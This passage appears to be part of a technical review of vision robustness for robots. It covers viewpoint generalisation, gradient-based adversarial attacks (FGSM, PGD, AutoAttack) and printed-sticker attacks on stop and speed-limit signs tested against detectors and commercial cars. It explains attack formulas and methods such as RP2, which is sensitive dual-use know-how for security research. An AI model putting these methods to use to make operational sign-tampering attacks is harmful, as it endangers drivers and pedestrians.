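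Nakura and colleagues did not find the same benefit. Their policy averaged 43.4 with camera conditioning and 44.1 with image-based position codes and no conditioning. Their policies also received the arm's position and, in the cabinet task, a wrist image, which may have left less for conditioning to add. How the camera information enters the network may also matter. In *RayViT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Jiang and colleagues' method on 16 kitchen tasks, training on a fixed set of cameras. It averaged 21.8% with the cameras in place and 21.4% after they moved. An ordinary image policy fell from 42.7% to 24.0%, a larger relative drop, but it scored higher in both settings. One version of RayViT, which feeds the same information into a pretrained vision transformer through attention, fell only from 43.2% to 37.0%.

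### Training on synthesised views

A laboratory with recordings from a single camera can generate images from other viewpoints. *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis* (Tian, Wulfe and colleagues, 2024) presents VISTA, a method in which an image generator redraws each frame from a random camera position while the recorded action stays the same. The policy trained on these images needs neither depth data nor camera calibration, and it runs no slower when deployed.

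The benefit of synthesised views depends on the quality of the generated images. Tian and colleagues moved the camera by up to 90° around the robot in six simulated tasks. Average success was 21.6% without synthesised views, 27.2% with a general image generator and 40.8% after they fine-tuned the generator on other robot tasks. With true images from the simulator, it was 79.5%. On a real arm that had to place a cup on a saucer, the policy without synthesised views failed in all 30 trials from three new viewpoints. With the fine-tuned generator, it succeeded in 14 of 40 trials from four new viewpoints.

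Gottam and colleagues found no overall benefit from VISTA, with 7.5% success at random viewpoints with or without it. Their camera positions spanned half a circle and reached directly overhead, so the generator had to fill in much of each image. In one frame it removed the cube the robot was meant to pick up, and in another it added a second cube while the robot was already holding one. Since each image is still paired with its recorded action, such errors teach the policy the wrong response.

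Their own method records each demonstration with five cameras, reconstructs the scene in 3D and renders new views from the reconstruction. Success at random viewpoints rose to 40.5%. They compared training with and without the rendered views on only one task, where success was 24% with the five real camera views alone and 40% with the rendered views added. *Efficient Camera Pose Augmentation for View Generalization in Robotic Policy Learning* (2026) also found that rendering views from a reconstructed scene helped both Diffusion Policy and π0, but with smaller camera movements.

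*ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses extra images to teach the policy geometry instead of actions. During training, an ACT policy also predicts the position and orientation of the gripper and the object relative to the camera. The labels come mostly from simulated scenes with many camera positions, and the trained policy needs only ordinary colour images. In simulation, average success at unseen viewpoints rose from 37.4% to 78.4%. It was 55.2% when the policy predicted only the object's position and orientation, and 45.2% when it predicted only the gripper's.

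On a real arm with four new camera positions, the ordinary policy succeeded in 5 of 160 trials, VISTA in 49 and ViewPACT in 109. ViewPACT's success rate was 78.8% for the two smaller camera movements and 57.5% for the two larger ones. In simulation, the same approach helped less with other changes, raising success from 14% to 25% in new scenes and from 24% to 34% with new objects.

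## Pixel changes computed to cause errors

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses a network's weights to calculate which pixel changes within a limit ε will cause the most error. The changes are therefore aimed at that particular network, unlike those caused by a moved camera or a new table top. Tests on ImageNet mostly use an ε of 4/255, a change that a person can hardly see.

### From a linear score to the fast gradient sign method

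Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values x(i) by a weight w(i) and adding up the products. Changing each value by δ(i) changes the score by the sum of w(i)δ(i). To raise the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative:

δ = ε sign(w), and the score rises by ε Σ |w(i)| = ε m n

Here m is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of ε = 4/255, the aligned change moves the score by about 23.6. If the signs of the change are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by ε m √n, or about 0.06. The aligned change has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one, although both alter each pixel by the same amount.

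Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and used it to explain why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Their attack caused a network trained to read handwritten digits to make errors on 89.4% of the images. Training the same kind of network on digits with random noise of the same size lowered that figure only to 86.2%.

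A deep network is not linear, but for a small enough change its loss J behaves almost as if it were. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels then takes the place of the weights, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x(attacked) = x + ε sign(∇J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image x. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also computes this one, so the attack takes a single forward and backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, by moving each pixel value by about one brightness step. On CIFAR-10, with larger pixel changes, a convolutional network misclassified 87% of the attacked images and assigned its wrong predictions an average probability of 96.6%. A robot that ignores only low-confidence predictions would have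 accepted most of these errors.

### Projected gradient descent

A single large step is best only if the loss keeps rising in the same direction. Suppose changing one pixel by δ raises the loss by 4δ − δ², and the budget is 4. The slope is positive at δ = 0, so FGSM jumps to δ = 4, where the loss is the same as at the start. An attack that takes steps of 1 and checks the slope before each one stops at δ = 2, where the loss has risen by 4.

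Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such small steps for all pixels at once:

x(t+1) = clip[x(t) + α sign(∇J(θ, x(t), y))]

α is the step size, and clip returns every value that has strayed too far to within ε of its original. If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 4, a step from 104 to 105 ends back at 104. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates how vulnerable networks are in the worst case, and that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can make repeated attacks more effective.

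Projected gradient descent (PGD) can end at different points depending on where it starts, so it might miss a much more harmful change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse changes than PGD does. This conjecture is reasonable for ordinary networks but fails for those with misleading gradients.

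### AutoAttack and the score of a normal ResNet-50

Whoever runs PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and poor choices make a network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore put together AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with the same settings for every model:

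- PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls.
- The same procedure with a loss based on ratios of class scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries.

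*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks models using AutoAttack, which counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. The model table published with the software on PyPI, the Python package repository, lists a normally trained ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. The standard ResNet-50 still correctly classifies about 39% of ImageNet-C's corrupted images, although many of those look far worse to a person. Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 did badly even at about a sixteenth of this budget, so a slightly excessive budget does not explain the zero.

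### Attacks on segmentation networks

Robots often need an output for every pixel rather than one label per image. A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel, for example to separate the road from the pavement. An attacker can add up the losses of all the pixels and use the gradient of the total to change the image.

In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested segmentation networks on Pascal VOC, a set of internet photographs, and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes taken from cars. They reported the share of the intersection over union (IoU) on clean images that remained under attack.

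FCN8 and DeepLab v2 were each tested with VGG-16 and ResNet-101 backbones. Both were more robust with ResNet, most clearly under FGSM. A stronger attack took repeated steps towards the class the network scored as least likely. All the networks did badly under it, so the gap between the most and least robust narrowed. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, FCN8 kept 26.4% of its clean score with ResNet and 15.2% with VGG.

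Even that remaining gap may overstate ResNet's advantage. The repeated attack took only 10 steps at this budget, and on Cityscapes it did less harm than FGSM at large budgets. A well-tuned attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as a single step, so a stronger attack was probably possible. Arnab and colleagues leave open why residual connections should help. They also found that the number of weights was a poor guide to robustness. E-Net, a 1.5-megabyte network for small devices, was often about as robust as a network 341 times its size.

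Later work shows that a ResNet backbone offers little protection in segmentation. Çağatan and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+, a successor of DeepLab v2, on eight frozen ResNet-50 backbones. With the supervised backbone, IoU on Pascal VOC fell from 74.2% to 16.5% under attack. With the seven self-supervised backbones, it fell to between 18.9% and 20.5%, so the pretraining method changed the result by at most four percentage points. They suspect that the parts added for segmentation override whatever robustness the backbone has. The study doesn't include a VGG backbone, so it doesn't retest the older comparison.

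### Why such small changes work

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to near-linear behaviour in many dimensions. Designers choose components such as the ReLU because they are nearly linear and therefore easy to train, so the argument about linear models applies to the whole network. Linear models are fragile. A logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% normally and 99% under attack. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this explanation generally accepted but argued for a different one.

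*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and if the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its attacked version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and a step in the FGSM direction crossed more of them than a step in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues also found that the most harmful changes resemble the gradient less and less as the budget grows. These results rule out the strict version of the linear explanation, but many tiny contributions could still add up, because a function made of many pieces can rise fairly steadily. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain. The product ε m n grows in proportion to n only if the average weight stays the same size, and earlier work cited by Singla and colleagues found that gradients in real networks grow more slowly,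 with √n.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise because image data contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small change can reverse. For example, a faint texture might measure +1 in most photographs of cats and −1 in most photographs of dogs, while the outline of the ears measures +50 and −50. If the budget allows a shift of 2, the attacker can reverse the texture but barely affect the outline. Training rewards only accuracy, so it encourages the network to use both patterns.

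For their main evidence, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the photographs with those classes. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat". These labels look wrong to people, but a new network trained on the altered photographs learned patterns that also worked on ordinary images. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile patterns can account for much, perhaps all, of the accuracy on some image sets. The paper also argues that many of these patterns are small parts of the patterns people recognise, not a separate code.

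The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that useful, fragile patterns exist, but not that every attack uses them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes attacked images that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without adding or removing any such pattern. Another difficulty, raised by Çağatan and colleagues, is that earlier research found these patterns less useful for networks trained by self-supervised methods than for supervised ones. If the fragile patterns were purely a property of the images, the training method should matter less.

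Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, propose a cause that is specific to convolutional networks. Take two grey images of d pixels, one with a single white dot (+1) and one with a single black dot (−1). A linear classifier without further constraints can look at the dot alone, and the margin, the gap that separates the two classes, is 2. Now require the same answer wherever the dot is. The best such classifier gives every pixel the same weight, 1/√d, so it can use only the average brightness. Its scores for the two images are 1/√d and −1/√d, and the margin shrinks to

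2/√d

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.009. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/50,176 of the dot's brightness is enough to change the label from "white dot" to "black dot". Singla and colleagues proved a similar result for a very wide two-layer convolutional network and saw the same shrinking margin in real trained networks.

Their best-controlled test on real images used handwritten digits and one convolutional layer whose padding they varied. The network kept its answer after 18% of random shifts with no padding and 98% with full padding. The more shift-invariant versions were less robust to attack. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent of the convolutional networks under shifts (78%, against more than 85% for the others) and the most robust to weak attacks. Two vision transformers were also less consistent and more robust than two ResNets.

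The ImageNet comparisons are weak evidence because these networks differ in many other ways. Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched a transformer once it had a smoother activation function, which would be surprising if shift invariance were the main problem. Singla and colleagues also found a counterexample in which the classes were waves of different frequencies, and an attack needed about twice as large a change to fool the convolutional network as to fool a fully connected one. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance harms robustness when it brings the classes closer together, not in general. Giving up shift invariance would be a bad choice for a robot anyway, because its camera moves all the time.

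I think these accounts are compatible. A network may learn fragile patterns from the data, combine them almost linearly and, in some tasks, lose margin through shift invariance. None of the experiments measures how much each effect contributes in a standard ResNet-50.

### Transfer between models

The linear argument also shows why a change computed on one network can transfer to another, even if the two are only slightly alike. Suppose the weights of two linear models have the same sign at 55% of the inputs and opposite signs at 45%. A change aligned with the first model then moves the second model's score by a tenth of 23.6, or about 2.4, which is still about 39 times the effect of random signs. If fragile patterns come from the data, networks trained on similar data should share them, which also favours transfer, whereas blind spots in one network's weights should transfer poorly.

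Arnab and colleagues measured transfer between segmentation networks on Pascal VOC. They computed pixel changes on DeepLab v2 with a ResNet backbone, at a budget of 8/255, and applied them to other networks. The figures are shares of clean IoU, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Network that received the changed images | FGSM | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked network itself | 37.7% | 15.5% |
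| FCN8, ResNet | 63.5% | 80.3% |
| FCN8, VGG | 65.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepLab v2, VGG | 66.9% | 86.3% |
| The attacked network, with images at half size | 84.8% | 96.9% |

The repeated attack did more damage to the network it was computed on but less to the others, probably because it fitted the details of one set of weights. Security testers should therefore not assume that the strongest white-box attack is the greatest danger to a robot with secret weights. However, many robots use a public backbone, which gives an attacker a much closer substitute for the robot's network than any of these pairs did.

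### Defences that only look strong

A model can do well on a robustness test because its defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

The next table gives the accuracies, in percent, of four of these models, all trained on CIFAR-10 and tested at a budget of about 8/255. One is the adversarially trained network of Mądry et al. The others come from papers by Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al.

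| Model | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

A tester who used only PGD with cross-entropy would have measured a robust accuracy of 89.5% for Pang's model, although the model has no robustness. For Xiao's model, the black-box search lowered accuracy more than any attack that uses gradients. This is a warning sign, since an attacker who knows more about the model should not do worse.

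Gradients can mislead through nothing more than the scale of the scores. Suppose the correct class has a score of 2 and its only rival a score of 1. The correct class then has a probability of 0.73, and the cross-entropy loss has a useful gradient. Multiply all scores by 1,000, and the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to 0. PGD then has no direction to follow and leaves the image as it was. Croce and Hein avoid this with a loss that does not depend on the scale:

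loss = −(correct score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 5, 4 and 1, where the first is correct, the loss is −0.25, and it stays −0.25 after multiplication by 1,000.

Other defences hide the gradient by rounding the input, adding randomness or running an optimisation inside the network. RobustBench excludes all three types because no standard test handles them reliably. Arnab and colleagues found that one such defence, applying random JPEG compression, blur or colour changes before segmentation, made the repeated attack much less effective. They then had the attacker average the gradient over 10 random versions of the transformation and compute gradients as if JPEG compression left the image unchanged. Against this stronger attack, compression and blur helped only marginally, and colour changes did not help.

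AutoAttack is only a minimum test, as Croce and Hein stress, and an attack designed for a particular defence may do better. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so easy to detect that they would rarely succeed in practice, and that the attack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. This objection matters for robots that check their images before acting on them. But AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, so how easily it is detected is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who does.

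### What the pixel budget leaves out for a robot

The standard attack changes the digital image after the camera has recorded it. On a robot, this requires access to the camera stream, for example through compromised software or an unprotected network link. An attacker with that much access might replace whole frames or send false commands to the motors, and would need tiny changes only to avoid notice. In Arnab and colleagues' tests, changes of at most a quarter of a brightness step per pixel lowered every segmentation network's score by at least 9%, but rounding to whole pixel values in the stream would usually erase such changes.

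Computing speed also limits these attacks. At 30 frames per second, a PGD attack with 100 steps needs 3,000 forward and backward passes every second, while FGSM needs 30. An attacker can avoid this computation by using a universal perturbation, a single change computed in advance for many images.

An attacker without access to the stream has to alter something in the scene, which the camera then sees from changing distances and angles. In the last row of the transfer table, using half-size images removed almost all of the repeated attack's effect. When Arnab and colleagues computed the changes for several image sizes together, the half-size network kept only 20.0% of its clean score instead of 96.9%. They also describe another team's experiment, in which the team photographed road signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, computed attacks on the photographs and printed the results. A sign made for one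 distance fooled the detector at that distance but not at the other.

Printing adds errors because ink and lighting do not reproduce the calculated colours exactly. A printed pattern covers only part of the image, but it can change pixels there by more than four brightness steps. A network with high robust accuracy at 4/255 may still be easy to fool with a sticker that changes a few hundred pixels by 200 steps each. Croce and colleagues accordingly call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient.

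Robust accuracy also requires each output to be either right or wrong. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the curvature of the road ahead, which is a continuous number. Almost any change to the image alters this number slightly, so a tester has to decide how large an error must be to count. In a closed loop, a small constant error can also matter more than a large error in a single frame. Lechner and colleagues therefore let the networks drive in a simulator and counted how often the car left the road.

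## Altered traffic signs, from research models to cars on sale

Anyone who can reach a stop sign can put a sticker on it, without access to a car's software or camera stream. Stickers aren't subject to the tight limits on pixel changes used in digital attacks, but the pattern has to work in whatever image the camera records.

### What a printed attack must survive

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes why it is hard to fool a classifier by altering a real sign. The camera's distance and angle keep changing. A US stop sign is about 76 cm wide, so it appears 76 pixels wide at 10 m and 15 pixels wide at 50 m in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A 5 cm detail on a sticker shrinks from five pixels to one. Light, weather and printing change the colours, and the attacker cannot alter the background. The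 camera doesn't register very faint changes, so the team shaped its stickers like graffiti, which people are used to ignoring.

Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for one change δ that works in many photographs of the sign:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + average over i of J(f(x(i) + T(i)(M·δ)), y*)

The mask M confines the change to the area of the sticker, λ sets the penalty for large changes, and N penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. The photographs x(i) vary in distance, angle and light, and T(i) turns and scales the sticker to match each one. J is the loss of the network f for the wrong label y* that the attacker wants. Averaging over the photographs favours a pattern that keeps working as the camera moves.

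### Stickers on a stop sign

The team attacked two small convolutional sign classifiers, neither of them a ResNet. They photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away, and then filmed it from a car driving at up to 20 mph. An attack counted as successful only if the network classified the sign as one particular speed limit.

| Altered stop sign | Network | Fixed positions | Moving car |
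|---|---|---|---|
| Full poster with subtle changes | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 67% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

A sticker on a microwave oven also made Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, label it a phone in 9 of 10 photographs.

For the sign tests, the team cropped every image to the sign by hand. With random crops, the black and white stickers produced the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases on the first network and 60% on the second. The networks still gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. In a car, a detector has to find the sign first, instead of a person cropping the image.

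### The argument that moving cars need not worry

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues concluded in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's movement would protect it, because it would read an altered sign correctly in most frames and so make the right decision most of the time. They printed altered signs on A4 paper and showed them to YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a single pass. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by a repeated gradient attack and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 m, it detected 27% and 28%, respectively.

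The result at 1.5 m is weak evidence because the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs too. The team also computed each pattern for a single image, so the experiment did not test patterns designed to work at many distances.

That October, the group tested Eykholt and colleagues' stickers and posters in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). YOLO detected the altered signs about as well as real ones, and so did Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then labels them. The group suspected that cropping by hand had removed most of the variation in size and position. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern shifts within them. Lu and colleagues claimed only that no one had shown a detector could be fooled, not that it was impossible.

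Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed an attack to withstand movement by averaging the attacker's objective over random distances, rotations, lighting and printing errors. They 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception-v3 labelled it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16, and as a turtle in 2.

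In December 2017, three of the sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported fooling a detector themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They computed three patterns from videos of approaches to stop signs. All three reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when the team inserted them into videos digitally. Two of them worked only occasionally when printed. The third, which changed the sign most drastically, worked better, perhaps partly because the sign stood out poorly against a tree.

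Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then extended RP2 with random positions and rotations. They computed the patterns on YOLO v2 and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure transfer. These are the shares of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign:

| Altered sign | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
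|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The videos started only 9 m from the sign, and the team gives no comparable figures for an unaltered sign. In a preliminary test, stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 report nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames.

The sceptics were therefore wrong to suggest that detectors might be safe, but right that a pattern has to be large and visible and that real conditions weaken its effect. Both groups assumed that a car would act on what it detected in most frames, and neither had tested a car's own sign recognition.

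### One car on a test track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, ran that test on an unnamed car with speed-limit signs. The team, from Harman International, had no access to the car's network, so they computed the patterns on their own small classifiers. They used only shades of grey so that the patterns could pass for wear or sun damage.

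Before printing anything, they showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen, filmed them from various angles at 7 to 15 m, and passed the images to a different classifier. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it recognised the unaltered sign. They chose a smaller set of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so in almost every lap. These signs were the best candidates, so an attacker who printed patterns without screening them would probably do worse. The team counted a sign as successful if the car showed the wrong limit or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. They counted no reaction as a failure of the attack, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. In a test of whether an attack can hide a sign, no reaction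 would count as a success.

### Four cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They call the cars C1 to C4 and say only that these are four of the following five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

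Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs from the cars with three kinds of printed patches that had already transferred between models in the physical world. The first was the RP2 sticker attack, and the second came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018). *Seeing isn't Believing* measured success by the share of video frames in which the patches fooled YOLO v3 or a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. The third, FTE, had fooled one unnamed commercial car in a 2022 study. None of the three had public code, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original authors.

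The team computed each attack on two research detectors, YOLO v5 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Three attacks, two detectors and five sign functions across the four cars gave 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park in bright sun, starting about 50 m from the sign and driving at 5 mph. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to know about it.

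In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The other two were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack computed on YOLO v5. Both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, but neither hid the speed limit sign from that car. FTE had no effect on any car.

The overall success rate was 6.67% of complete approaches to a sign. Transfer success in the original papers averaged 51.6%, but that figure measures something different. It is the mean of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, and the 18.9% is the share of outdoor frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the stickered sign.

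Three runs per combination also leave a lot of uncertainty. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. But the 84 failures across the 28 combinations make it very unlikely that these attacks usually work on these cars.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it includes every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. They informed all four makers of the results and agreed not to identify the models more precisely.

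### A sign that stays in memory

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the team parked each car and held an unaltered sign beside the road for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, for example by displaying a speed limit as they passed the spot. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds, so Wang and colleagues infer that each of these cars stores a sign's type and location until it has passed the sign, a behavior they call spatial memorization.

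With such a memory, the car doesn't need to recognise a sign in most frames, and one clear view may be enough. This makes it harder to hide a real sign from the car, but also easier to fool the car with a false one.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation for the failed attacks, as a comparison of the functions shows:

| Car and sign | Attacks that worked | Sign still stored after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
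| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The only function that failed has this memory, and the only one without it resisted all six attacks. At least for C1, the patterns probably just did not transfer to the car's network.

The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the slower car has far more time to get one clear view of the sign.

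### Hiding a sign and inventing one

Suppose that a car has k chances to store a sign, and that an attack works at each chance with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time:

P(hidden) = p^k

A false sign has to fool the car only once:

P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each approach gives ten chances, an attack that has a 90% probability of hiding a sign at each one succeeds in 0.9^10, or 35%, of approaches. An attack that has only a 10% probability of creating a false sign at each one succeeds in 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

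Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning in their two metrics, but allow success to vary with distance. They divide the approach, of length d, into n stretches and measure f(i), the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works:

SysHA = Π f(i)^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − f(i))^(d/(nvt))

SysHA applies to attacks that hide a sign, and SysAA applies to attacks that create a false one. Here v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store a sign, so d/(vt) is the number of chances it has to store one. If the attack works equally well in every stretch, the formulas reduce to the simple ones above.

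The result depends heavily on the storage time t. Ten chances over 30 m at 30 mph correspond to a t of about 0.22 seconds. The parked cars stored signs that were visible for one second, which shows only that t is at most one second. If t is a full second, the car has 2.2 chances. An attack that hides a sign with 90% success at each chance then works in 79% of approaches, and one that creates a false sign with 10% success at each chance works in 21%. Because t is uncertain, Wang and colleagues average over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, and also over speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

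The metrics were applied to printed signs filmed outdoors and processed by research detectors. RP2 hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames when tested on the network it was computed on, but its SysHA was only 6.6%. Between 5 and 10 m from the sign, it worked in just 10% of frames, so a car would get many clear views of the sign over that stretch alone. For the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1%.

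The same paper's false-sign attack succeeded in a smaller share of frames than its hiding attack but did better on the new metrics, with a SysAA of 87.6%. When the team transferred the attacks to six other research detectors, the false-sign attack scored 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%. No one has confirmed this difference on the four cars, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on them.

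The ten chances are not independent, because successive frames show nearly the same sign in nearly the same light, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If all ten succeed or fail together, hiding works in 90% of approaches and the false sign in 10%, which reverses the earlier ranking. If the chances are positively related, the true figure is between 35% and 90% for hiding and between 10% and 65% for the false sign.

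In the car tests, every combination either failed in all three runs or succeeded in all three, which suggests that chance played a small part. This is consistent with the outcome depending mainly on how well a pattern matches a particular car's network. If so, an attacker who finds a matching pattern might hide a sign much more reliably than the formula predicts, as happened with C2.

### VISAT: a ResNet on cropped signs

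Carmakers do not disclose which networks their cars use, so these tests do not measure the robustness of a ResNet. The ResNet-50 in the study was part of the research detector that the team used to compute attacks. The tests recorded what the cars displayed, which can reveal a system error but not a task failure such as driving through a junction.

In *VISAT*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) directly tested a ResNet-152 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Their dataset has about 303,000 sign images in 401 classes, cropped from street photographs taken around the world. The networks only classified the crops, so the benchmark does not test whether they can find the sign, the step that caused the dispute in 2017.

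On clean images, ResNet-152 misclassified 7.5% of signs and ViT-B/32 misclassified 7.0%. The team then applied the ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four extra types, at all five severities. The average error rates were:

| Corruption | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 36.3% | 13.7% |
| Weather | 30.1% | 23.6% |
| Digital effects | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Blur | 8.5% | 7.6% |

Blur had little effect, although it greatly reduces ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues point out that many signs were far from the camera, so the training crops are small and already blurred. The transformer did better in every group, most clearly under noise, but one pair of networks is not enough to establish whether architecture is the reason.

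Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks raised the error rate to 99.96% for the ResNet and 100% for the transformer. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.2, or 51 of the 255 brightness steps, which is almost 13 times the usual limit of 4/255. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how either network performs under small changes.

The attacks transferred in only one direction. Images altered to fool the ResNet raised the transformer's error only from 7.0% to 8.3%, while images altered to fool the transformer raised the ResNet's error to 99.96%. That figure is suspicious because attacking the ResNet directly produced exactly the same error. The ResNet may have given the same answer for almost every heavily altered image, whatever the pattern. Testing it on random changes of the same size would be a useful check.

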